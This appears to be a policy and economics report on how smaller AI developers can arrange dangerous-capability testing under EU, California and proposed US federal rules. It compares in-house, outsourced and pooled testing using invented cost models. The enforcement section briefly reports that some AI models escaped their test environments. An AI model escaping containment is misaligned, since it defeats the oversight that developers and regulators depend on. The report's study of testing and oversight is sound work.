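Under one of the exceptions, a developer may go ahead without external evaluators if it fails to appoint qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. Its own staff must still run the full evaluations. It must also count the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify its use of the exception to the AI Office. The Code does not specify whether a search has failed if evaluators are available but too expensive.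 A cautious developer would open its call at least two months before release, to allow four weeks for the search and four for testing.

After release, the developer must still give external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to give access, so an open-weight developer has already met much of this requirement.

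Signatories that are small and medium-sized firms or small mid-caps can give the AI Office less detailed reports, and can make one board member responsible for overseeing risk instead of a committee. The EU usually defines the first group as firms with fewer than 250 staff and the second as firms with fewer than 750, with limits on turnover or assets as well. Both groups can also ask the Office for help with external evaluation. Under the Code, the Office "may provide support or resources", so it can refuse, or offer a list of names to a firm that needs money. The Commission's page on the Code lists many small signatories but mentions no case of one receiving help.

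The Code also encourages pooling. Its signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure in a recital, an introductory statement of principle. Two start-ups could build a shared hacking test for their internal evaluations, within the limits of competition law. The recital does not exempt them from outside testing, though, and an evaluator they owned together would hardly count as independent.

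### Comparing a model with a safe reference model

The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It reached the market before the EU published the chapter, or its developer completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its report.
2. The company making the comparison has sufficient visibility into the model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
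3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that add no material risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models, and no other reason, that would materially increase the risk.

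Suppose a company of thirty people released a model in March 2025 and now wants to release its successor. The old model meets the first condition because of its date. It meets the second because the Code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into its own models. If nothing alarming has happened since its release, it can serve as the reference. The company then compares the two models risk by risk, with these invented results:

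| Risk | Old model's score | New model's score | Other relevant change | Outside test needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 48% | 47% | None | No |
| Cyberattacks | 22% | 30% | None | Yes |
| Loss of control | 15% | 15% | Can work unattended for a day | Yes |
| Manipulation | 40% | 38% | None | No |

The company has to look for outside specialists for only two of the four risks, which halves the estimated bill. It cannot claim an exemption for cyberattacks because the new model has a higher hacking score. The scores for loss of control are equal, but a model that works unattended for a day could cause harm in ways the old one could not.

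On a weapons benchmark with 400 questions, chance alone can produce a difference of a few points, so the new model might really be slightly better than the old one. The Code requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for such errors. The company could get a more reliable result by running several thousand questions, which would still cost far less than hiring a weapons specialist for four weeks.

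Under the Code, a developer is assumed to have sufficient visibility into another company's model only if it can get all the information that a full risk assessment would need, including the weights, so a rival's closed model would not work as the reference. Open-weight models often come without details of their training data or the original test results, and a newcomer would have to persuade the model's maker to share them. The exception therefore favours established developers, which can use their own earlier models.

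A developer whose model is weaker than one that anyone can download is exempt from the Code's commitment to protect its model against theft, but Samwald and colleagues include no such exemption from outside evaluation. An exemption can also lapse. If new evidence shows that the reference model was not safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

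### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. A legal briefing on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.

One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, which did not concern testing, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A small developer is more likely to have received a request from this second set.

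In November, Virkkunen told journalists that the AI Office was analysing the replies about outside testing. It had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that escaped from their test environments. The Commission had learned of some of these escapes from the press. Virkkunen said information requests always come first and investigations could follow. Later that month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

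A small company that ignores such a request, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That maximum could exceed a start-up's annual revenue, although the size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the offence. If the company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for the most advanced models.

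Enforcement can also help small firms. A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office if the model's developer breaks the Act. The chemistry company, for example, could complain if the original developer withheld technical documentation or other information that the Act entitles it to.

### California's registered auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to be registered with a state agency. According to Mondaq, a covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A two-week test of whether a model can explain how to make nerve gas would probably fall outside that definition unless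 a state law made the test necessary.

Registration is mostly paperwork. An auditor supplies its contact details, qualifications, services and working procedures, then keeps its reports for at least ten years. The independence rules may affect small clients more. An auditor cannot evaluate its own earlier work, so a start-up that paid a firm to design its safety process would need a different firm to audit that process.

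SB 813 adds a voluntary higher rank for auditors that can demonstrate expertise in AI risks, called the independent verification organisation. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under this law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a judge might count it in the developer's favour. This is a weak reason for a start-up with few customers to buy an audit, but it could matter more to a company whose chatbot has vulnerable users.

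Newsom brought some deadlines forward in an executive order of 18 September, and the state now has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. He also asked experts to consider placing verifiers inside frontier companies. If California adopted that idea, it would affect the largest developers first.

### The federal FRONTIER bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal bill in July 2026 that would require some developers to use outsiders. The bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would divide developers into three tiers, and each tier would also have the duties of those below it.

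| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; notice of serious incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; registration; a yearly outside audit |
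| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The licensed verifier has to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which is harder. Neither is the same as running a dangerous-capability test, though a verifier could hardly judge the safeguards without test results.

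A start-up would need huge investment to reach even the middle tier. But the bill counts affiliates together, so a ten-person subsidiary of a technology giant could fall in the top tier. The bill does not make clear whether a small company that fine-tunes a frontier model has "trained" one. The computing total includes the original training as well as later changes, so a model that began above 10²⁶ operations stays above that threshold after fine-tuning. If the company does count as having trained a frontier model, it would have to publish a report and give notice of incidents, but it would not need an outside audit.

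The federal bill HB9925 is not law. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The original text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California and New York laws among the bill's targets. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in place, but the full revised text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

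Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). After that date, sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Because the present tiers may change, it would be risky for a small developer to base its testing plans on them.

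### Relief or bottleneck

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that it covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is largely accurate, since no company below the top two tiers would need an outside audit. SB 53 and RAISE spare small firms in much the same way. But in the EU, a start-up that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations needs external evaluators, just as Google does.

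The worry about a bottleneck concerns what happens to the firms that the law leaves alone. It runs roughly like this:

1. The law makes the largest developers hire approved evaluators.
2. Few evaluators are approved, and the largest developers take most of their time.
3. Customers, insurers and investors come to expect an approved evaluator's report from everyone.
4. Small developers have to wait longer or pay more for something that the law never required of them.

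The FRONTIER bill contains some protection against the second step. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the government first licenses one that can take on a client. But one such verifier would be enough to start that year, even if six companies needed one. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work to unlicensed firms, which should help, and a government watchdog would report every year on the state of the market.

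Other parts of the bill could make the shortage worse. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of revenue, so an evaluator that depends on fees from AI start-ups might have to choose between those clients and a licence. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the fault and the developer had failed to act. This would give verifiers a reason to avoid clients with poor records, which many start-ups have.

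The danger is smaller in California and the EU. California's basic registration requires no proof of special expertise, so most serious firms should be able to register. The EU has no list of approved evaluators, so each developer chooses its own and explains the choice to the AI Office. Developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one are excepted, so a shortage need not block a release, but it would leave some models without an outside test.

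The third step is the most speculative, but there are early signs of it. The briefing on Mondaq advises investors to check whether an AI company has had an audit, and to ask further questions if it has not. Investors could be asking start-ups about audits in 2027, well before any law requires one. SB 813 may keep the cost down, because it requires California to let companies reuse similar audits they have already paid for, including some under the international standard ISO 42001. Those companies would then need only a check of what the earlier audits did not cover.

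## When each arrangement is the better choice

Reusing an audit makes outsourcing cheaper, but whether outsourcing then costs less than testing in-house or joining a pool depends on how often the company releases models, how unusual they are, and what it needs to keep confidential. Economists have studied such "make or buy" choices in other industries since the 1930s, but their studies don't cover AI testing, so they apply to smaller developers only by analogy.

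### Transaction costs

Coase observed in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that economists thought of the economy as coordinated by prices. This leaves open why firms exist, since a manager inside a firm assigns work without negotiating a price. *Make, buy, or ally* (Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar, 2006) explains that Coase thought the choice between a firm and the market depends mainly on transaction costs. A developer that outsources has to find a tester, agree on a scope and check the report for every engagement, while it can hire an employee under a single contract.

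Transaction costs are hard to measure, so for decades economists cited Coase's idea more than they used it. Oliver Williamson made it testable in 1975 by linking these costs to features that researchers could observe. Later researchers distinguished several kinds of uncertainty. Applied to safety testing, their predictions are roughly as follows:

- **Specific assets:** A test written for one product is worth little to anyone else. Once a tester has built it, either side can press the other for better terms, so the developer should build it in-house.
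- **Behaviour that is hard to check:** A clean report could mean a safe model or a lazy tester. This also favours in-house testing.
- **Changing technology:** If this year's tests will be useless next year, the developer should buy them and stay free to switch suppliers.
- **Changing volume:** If the number of releases is hard to predict, the theory favours in-house staff, because a manager can reassign them without renegotiating a contract.
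- **Frequency:** A developer that releases often can spread the cost of a permanent team over more tests.

In the theory, buying is the default because competition keeps suppliers efficient. That argument is weak for weapons-related tests, where a small developer may find only one qualified supplier.

### Buying information

A developer that pays for an outside test is buying information, which is hard to sell. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) described the paradox that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it for free. Buyers who can't look first may go by what similar information was worth in the past. A start-up would then offer an unknown evaluator the price of an average report, even if that evaluator's reports are excellent.

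The paradox is most serious for finished information, such as a list of working jailbreaks for sale. It matters less when a developer commissions a test. *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* (Leppälä, 2013) argues that buyers can know beforehand whether information is relevant to them, and that the real doubt is whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. The twelve-person chemistry company knows it needs to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon. It doesn't know whether the tester is good enough to find out, so it should spend its time checking the tester's past work.

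Arrow also noted that information often costs very little to pass on, so society gains most if everyone can use it once it exists. But a developer that pays for a test and gives away the results earns nothing from them. This is the free-riding problem again, and it favours pools that collect the money in advance.

An hourly rate with a ceiling seems a better way to pay a safety tester than a fixed price. Hourly pay resembles the cost-plus military contracts that Arrow discusses, in which the buyer covers the supplier's costs and adds a fee. This protects the supplier from overruns but gives it less reason to save money. A tester who charges a fixed price has a reason to stop early, which is a worse fault in a safety test than overspending.

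### Keeping the work that teaches

Other economists think firms should keep work in-house if they learn from it, even when a supplier would do it for less. *In Search of Complementarity in the Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2004) builds on absorptive capacity, the knowledge a firm needs before it can find, judge and use outside knowledge. An engineer who has never tried to elicit a model's abilities will struggle to tell a thorough evaluation report from a superficial one. A developer should therefore keep the testing that helps its staff learn how to improve the next model, and contract out the repetitive parts.

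The three theories agree on some tasks and conflict on others:

| Task | Transaction costs | Arrow | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running standard jailbreak prompts | Buy | Share | Buy or share |
| Writing questions about one firm's product | In-house | In-house, since few others could use them | In-house |
| Eliciting a model's abilities | In-house, since effort is hard to check | Buy only from a tester with a good record | In-house |
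| Building hacking tests that date within months | Buy | Share | In-house only if security is the firm's business |

A developer with one release a year would struggle to recover the cost of a permanent evaluation team, but it also has the most to learn because its staff get so little practice. The best compromise is probably to hire an outside tester and have one of the developer's own engineers work alongside them.

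All three theories leave out customers' distrust of a developer's own results, which is often the main reason to use outside evaluators. They also assume that the developer could do the evaluation itself. A start-up without a virologist can't test for virology risks in-house, even if it would learn a lot from trying.

### What drug companies contract out

Drug companies make a similar choice when they run clinical trials. They can use their own staff to monitor the doctors who treat the patients, or pay a contract research organisation to do it. Azoulay (2004), in *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries*, found that companies tend to contract out trials that mainly produce routine data and keep those likely to produce new knowledge. The study covered 6,826 trials sponsored by 53 companies between 1995 and 1999, of which the companies contracted out 17%. Azoulay also interviewed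 staff at six drug and biotechnology companies and seven contractors.

Nobody records how much new knowledge a trial should produce, so Azoulay used the share of trial sites at academic medical centres as a proxy. Academic doctors build careers on discoveries more than on careful record-keeping, so a company that chooses many of them probably hopes to learn something. Academic centres made up 65% of the sites in the average in-house trial and 45% in the average contracted one. Azoulay then compared trials within the same company, allowing for their size, length and other features, and found that raising the academic share from 61% to 100% lowered the chance of contracting out from 17.3% to 14.0%. The effect was modest but remained when Azoulay compared only trials of the same drug.

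The interviews suggest that staff incentives were one reason. Contractors rewarded their staff for easily measured work, such as how fast they resolved data errors, and moved them between clients. "Anything beyond the contract you do not get," said one manager who oversaw suppliers. The drug companies' own monitors usually stayed with one drug, and their bonuses and promotions depended on a manager's judgement, so they had more reason to follow up something odd.

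In one trial of a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, private clinics enrolled patients much more slowly than academic centres. The monitors traced the delay to a required lung biopsy, which the clinics had to send away for analysis. The company replaced the biopsy with a specialised X-ray, and enrolment improved.

In AI testing, the routine work would be running a fixed benchmark and checking the scores, while the knowledge work would include noticing that a model gives bad advice only when a user mentions a child, and working out why. On Azoulay's evidence, a developer should outsource the benchmark run and have its own staff read the transcripts.

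That advice works only if the staff know what to look for. The drug companies in the sample, which included nine of the ten biggest spenders on research, knew more about their drugs than their contractors did. A small AI developer often hires a specialist because the specialist knows more. For weapons tests, it makes more sense to hire outsiders for their judgement and run the routine questions in-house, the reverse of what the drug companies did. Credibility also mattered little in the drug trials. The regulator's reviewers generally did not know who had monitored a trial, and the companies didn't give credibility as a reason for contracting out. An AI developer's customers are more likely to care who did the testing.

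Interviewees also reported that some contractors promised an experienced team and then sent beginners, which could easily happen to small AI developers. Contracts did not solve this, because a client couldn't prove whether an expert had left the contractor or moved to another client's project. A small developer could avoid this dispute with a clause that lets it cancel if the named specialist is unavailable for any reason.

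In-house evaluation can also suffer from bad incentives. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025) found that when drug companies began to reward managers for moving projects forward, the managers sent more of their company's own drugs into clinical trials, including less promising ones. A developer that ties its safety lead's bonus to the launch date should expect a similar effect.

### Evidence from 200 studies

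Geyskens and colleagues combined the results of 200 studies of make, buy and ally decisions, with a total sample of about 91,000. They define an alliance as a close, often open-ended relationship that depends more on trust and joint planning than on enforceable terms. A testing pool only partly fits this definition, because it also has members' fees and written rules. A long partnership with one evaluator is arguably closer.

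The table gives the size of each effect. A figure of 0.19 means that when the feature rises by one standard deviation, the choice shifts 0.19 standard deviations towards the arrangement in that column. A negative figure means that the choice shifts towards buying.

| Feature of the work | In-house instead of buying | Alliance instead of buying |
|---|---|---|
| Specific assets | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Unpredictable volume | 0.07 | −0.24 |
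| Unpredictable technology | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Behaviour that is hard to check | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight effects were in the direction Geyskens and colleagues predicted, but most were small, and they varied a lot between studies. Each feature is therefore one consideration among several for a developer. The three kinds of uncertainty together had a larger effect than specific assets, which contradicts Williamson's claim that specific assets matter most. Geyskens and colleagues could not test frequency because too few studies had measured it.

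The result for unpredictable volume is the most useful for a small developer. Partners in an alliance have to agree on every change, and a start-up that cancels half its releases may still owe its full share of a pool's costs. A developer that can't predict its release schedule is better off with a pool that charges mainly per test, or buying from an outside tester for another year.

Firms that followed the theory also performed better. The effect was 0.10 for in-house work and 0.44 for alliances. The alliance figure may be too high, because studies usually measure alliances through managers' impressions, and a manager who is pleased with the results may also speak well of the partner. There were also too few studies to compare alliances directly with in-house work, the comparison a developer would need when choosing between a pool and its own team.

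### Combining arrangements

Over the five years, most of the 53 drug companies contracted out some of their trials and ran the others themselves. Only two contracted out all their trials, and five contracted out none. Geyskens and colleagues note that firms often keep a small part of the work when they outsource the rest. They then know what the work costs and how hard it is, and can credibly threaten to take the rest back when the contract comes up for renewal.

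Cassiman and Veugelers tested whether such combinations make firms more successful at innovating. They used a 1993 survey of Belgian manufacturers, with complete data for 269 firms that were trying to innovate. "Making" meant doing research in-house. "Buying" meant licensing technology, contracting out research, taking over another company for its technology, or hiring away skilled staff. They measured success by the share of 1992 sales that came from products introduced or substantially improved since 1990.

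| Strategy | Firms | Share of sales from new products |
|---|---|---|
| Make and buy | 178 | 20.5% |
| Make only | 59 | 13.5% |
| Buy only | 16 | 9.7% |
| Neither | 16 | 14.9% |

Two activities are complementary if each is worth more when a firm also does the other. Among firms that did their own research, those that also bought technology had a share 7.0 points higher, but among firms that did no research, those that bought technology had a share 5.2 points lower. This difference remained after Cassiman and Veugelers allowed for firm size, research spending, exports and industry.

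But successful firms may be more likely to do both. Cassiman and Veugelers tried to correct for this by first predicting which strategy each firm would choose, and the evidence that the activities were complementary then disappeared. They blame their predictions, which were right only about 60% of the time. It's still plausible that a developer gets more out of an outside report if its own staff have run similar tests, but the Belgian data don't prove it, partly because the two smallest groups had just 16 firms each.

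A little evidence also supports combining outsourcing with pooling. Arvanitis, Woerter and colleagues (2015) found some indication in a Dutch sample that external and cooperative research are more beneficial together than separately. A pool could get this benefit by hiring outside specialists for all its members.

### A yearly cost comparison

Suppose a laboratory needs full tests for several serious risks each time it releases a model, and makes n releases a year. The figures below are invented to show how the comparison works. They are yearly totals in millions of dollars:

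- In-house: 1.5 + 0.05n
- Outsourced: 0.1 + 0.3n
- Pool with eight members: 0.35 + 0.15n

The $1.5 million for in-house testing would pay for about six specialists at the rates Bowley gives for security testers, and each release adds $50,000 in running costs. Outsourcing has a small fixed cost for contracts and an employee's time, but a full set of outside tests costs $300,000 per release.

The pool's test suite costs $2 million a year to build and maintain, more than the in-house team, because it has to work with more kinds of model. Each of the eight members pays $250,000 towards the suite, plus a $100,000 membership fee. Each run of the suite costs $50,000, and the laboratory spends another $100,000 per release on tests that the pool lacks.

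| Releases a year | In-house | Outsourced | Pool | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.55m | $0.40m | $0.50m | Outsourced |
| 2 | $1.60m | $0.70m | $0.65m | Pool |
| 6 | $1.80m | $1.90m | $1.25m | Pool |
| 11 | $2.05m | $3.40m | $2.00m | Pool |
| 12 | $2.10m | $3.70m | $2.15m | In-house |

With these figures, outsourcing is cheapest for one release a year, pooling for two to eleven, and in-house testing for twelve or more. If no pool is available, the laboratory should outsource for up to five releases a year and test in-house for six or more.

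The cost of pooling depends heavily on the number of members. With two, each pays $1 million towards the suite, and pooling is never the cheapest choice. It costs less than in-house testing only at fewer than four releases a year, and less than outsourcing only at seven or more. With three members, pooling is cheapest at five to seven releases a year. A pool that starts with two laboratories therefore needs either a third member soon or a grant.

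The pool's tests also have to suit the laboratory's models. If the laboratory had to spend $200,000 per release on missing tests instead of $100,000, even the eight-member pool would never be the sole cheapest option, though it would tie with outsourcing at five releases. Before joining, a laboratory should compare the pool's list of tests with its own list of risks. Felstead quotes the expectation in a 2023 EU regulation on joint research that cooperation will work best when the partners bring complementary skills. If all eight laboratories were good at the same things, they would probably lack the same skills too.

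A wrong forecast of the number of releases can be expensive. A laboratory that hires a team for twelve releases and then makes three pays $1.65 million, while outsourcing would have cost $1 million. One that relies on outside testers and unexpectedly makes twelve releases pays $3.7 million instead of $2.1 million, but it can start hiring halfway through the year. It's usually easier to add staff than to dismiss them, so a young laboratory should outsource or pool until its release schedule settles.

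### Adding the cost of leaks

These totals leave out the cost of leaked secrets. Suppose a leak would cost the laboratory $2 million. An outside tester has a 2% chance of causing one at each release, and a pool has a 5% chance because some members are rivals. The expected loss is then $40,000 per release for outsourcing and $100,000 for pooling:

- In-house: 1.5 + 0.05n
- Outsourced: 0.1 + 0.34n
- Pool with eight members: 0.35 + 0.25n

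Outsourcing is now cheapest for one or two releases, pooling for three to five, and in-house testing for six or more. Pooling is no longer cheapest at most of the release volumes where it was before. Its leaks cost only $100,000 per release, but it had been saving the laboratory fairly little at many of those volumes.

With these probabilities, pooling is never the cheapest option once a leak would cost about $3 million. If the secret is worth $5 million, outsourcing is cheapest for up to three releases, the two remaining options tie at four, and in-house testing is cheapest from five onward.

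A neutral manager could keep the members' information separate. If that lowered the pool's risk to the same 2%, pooling would again be cheapest for two to five releases a year, even with a $5 million secret. At four releases a year, it would save each member $350,000 over the next cheapest choice, so eight members could easily afford a good salary for the manager.

Azoulay's finding that leaks were a minor concern in drug trials gives some support to the assumption that an outside tester leaks less than a pool. The contractors in those trials did not sell competing drugs and received no patent rights under their contracts. Most AI evaluators don't sell competing models either. But assuming no harm from in-house leaks is too generous to in-house testing because, as Arrow pointed out, employees carry information with them when they change firms.

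A laboratory that releases its model weights can usually assume it would lose less from a leak than one that sells access to a closed model and relies on a secret training method. A laboratory that has no idea what a leak would cost can estimate the amount by asking how much it would pay to keep a rival from learning the secret for one year.

### Choosing stage by stage

A developer can use different arrangements for different stages of testing. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments choose who should develop a test in two steps, first looking for organisations that are capable and then for those that are suitable. A small developer can do the same for each stage. It can rule out anyone who can't do the work, possibly including itself, and compare the rest on cost, independence and what its own staff would learn.

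The table applies this to three imaginary developers.

| Stage | Five-person firm adapting an open model | Mid-sized laboratory releasing open weights | Laboratory entering the heaviest EU tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risks | Keep | Keep, with specialist advice | Keep, above the legal minimum |
| Building the tests | Keep product tests; use free suites for the rest | Share most; keep tests for its own specialities | Share most; keep a private set |
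| Eliciting abilities and running tests | Keep | Keep most; buy weapons tests | Keep and buy |
| Interpreting the results | Keep; buy a little expert advice | Keep; buy for weapons | Keep and buy |
| Deciding on release | Keep | Keep | Keep |

#### The five-person firm

The firm retrains an open-weight model every month to answer tenants' questions about housing law. The cost comparison above doesn't apply, because the firm doesn't need six specialists. Free test suites cover most general safeguards, so its fixed cost for in-house testing is perhaps ten days of one engineer's pay. A two-week outside test costs about $20,000, so buying one for every update would cost about $240,000 a year, more than the firm could sensibly spend on such a product.

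The engineer can run the same free safeguard tests before and after each round of retraining. The firm should also write about 200 questions based on real tenants' letters, including some from people about to lose their homes. If the model gives harmful advice in 2% of such cases, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 questions will expose the fault. A housing lawyer could spend two days writing the correct answers and another day reviewing the first set of failures. The firm can rely on the original developer's tests for dangerous abilities if that developer published them.

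The firm could also swap questions with companies that advise tenants in other countries. Joining a formal pool would take more of its time than it would save.

Several changes would reverse the advice. If the model starts sending letters or making payments for tenants, the firm should pay a security tester to attack the whole product before launch. If a city council wants to buy the service but doesn't trust the firm's own results, one outside test a year is worth the money. If the firm retrained the model on chemistry or hacking instead of housing law, it could no longer rely on the original ability tests and would need a specialist in the new subject.

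#### The mid-sized open-weight laboratory

The laboratory has 60 staff and releases four models a year, which are behind the frontier and work in several European languages. At that rate, the eight-member pool costs $0.95 million, outsourcing $1.3 million and in-house testing $1.7 million. Leaks matter less for this laboratory than for a closed developer, so pooling is a good choice for most of the test material.

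The laboratory should share the simulated company network for hacking tests, because the network works for any member's models. Pool members could also divide the languages among themselves, each writing and checking safeguard tests in the language its staff speak best. The laboratory's own staff should run the tests after each training stage and write tests for anything its models do unusually well.

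A smaller developer should hire specialists to test its model for weapons-related abilities, and give them a version that doesn't refuse requests. It should do this before every release that adds relevant abilities, even if it is sure of the result, and early enough that it can still withhold the model.

Outsourcing is cheaper if the pool is too small. At four releases, each member pays $1.2 million in a pool of four, slightly less than outsourcing would cost, but about $1.37 million in a pool of three. The laboratory should build its own test suite if it plans twelve releases a year or if the pool covers too few of its languages. It should outsource if the pool can't test a model in time, because a missing test is a stronger reason to delay a release when that release is permanent.

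#### The laboratory entering the heaviest EU tier

The laboratory has 150 staff and will soon train a model above the EU's computing threshold. If it follows the Code of Practice, its own staff must evaluate the model, and so must independent outsiders unless an exception applies. It therefore can't choose between in-house and outsourced testing, but it still has to decide how to get the tests its own staff will run.

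Using the earlier figures, a full in-house team plus outside evaluators would cost $1.6 million a year plus $350,000 per release. A laboratory could instead take most of its test material from a pool and hire two testers to run it, at $250,000 a year each. With the outside evaluators, this would cost $950,000 a year plus $450,000 per release. For one release a year, the laboratory would pay $1.4 million with the pool and $1.95 million with its own suite. Building the suite in-house is cheaper only at seven or more releases a year, and few laboratories will release that many models in this tier.

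The two testers should start work well before the big training run and practise on a smaller model. They can then help choose the outside evaluators and judge their work. They should also write a small private test set, so the laboratory can tell if a good result on the pool's tests comes from contamination.

If later models qualify for comparison with a safe reference model, the laboratory can spend less on outside tests for some risks. It should still keep the two testers, because someone has to run the comparison and notice when a new ability rules it out. If the laboratory expects to train only one such model, it could hire them on fixed-term contracts. If it decides to stay below the threshold, the legal duty to test largely no longer applies, and it can choose in the same way as the open-weight laboratory. It should treat leaks as more harmful, however, if its weights are closed.
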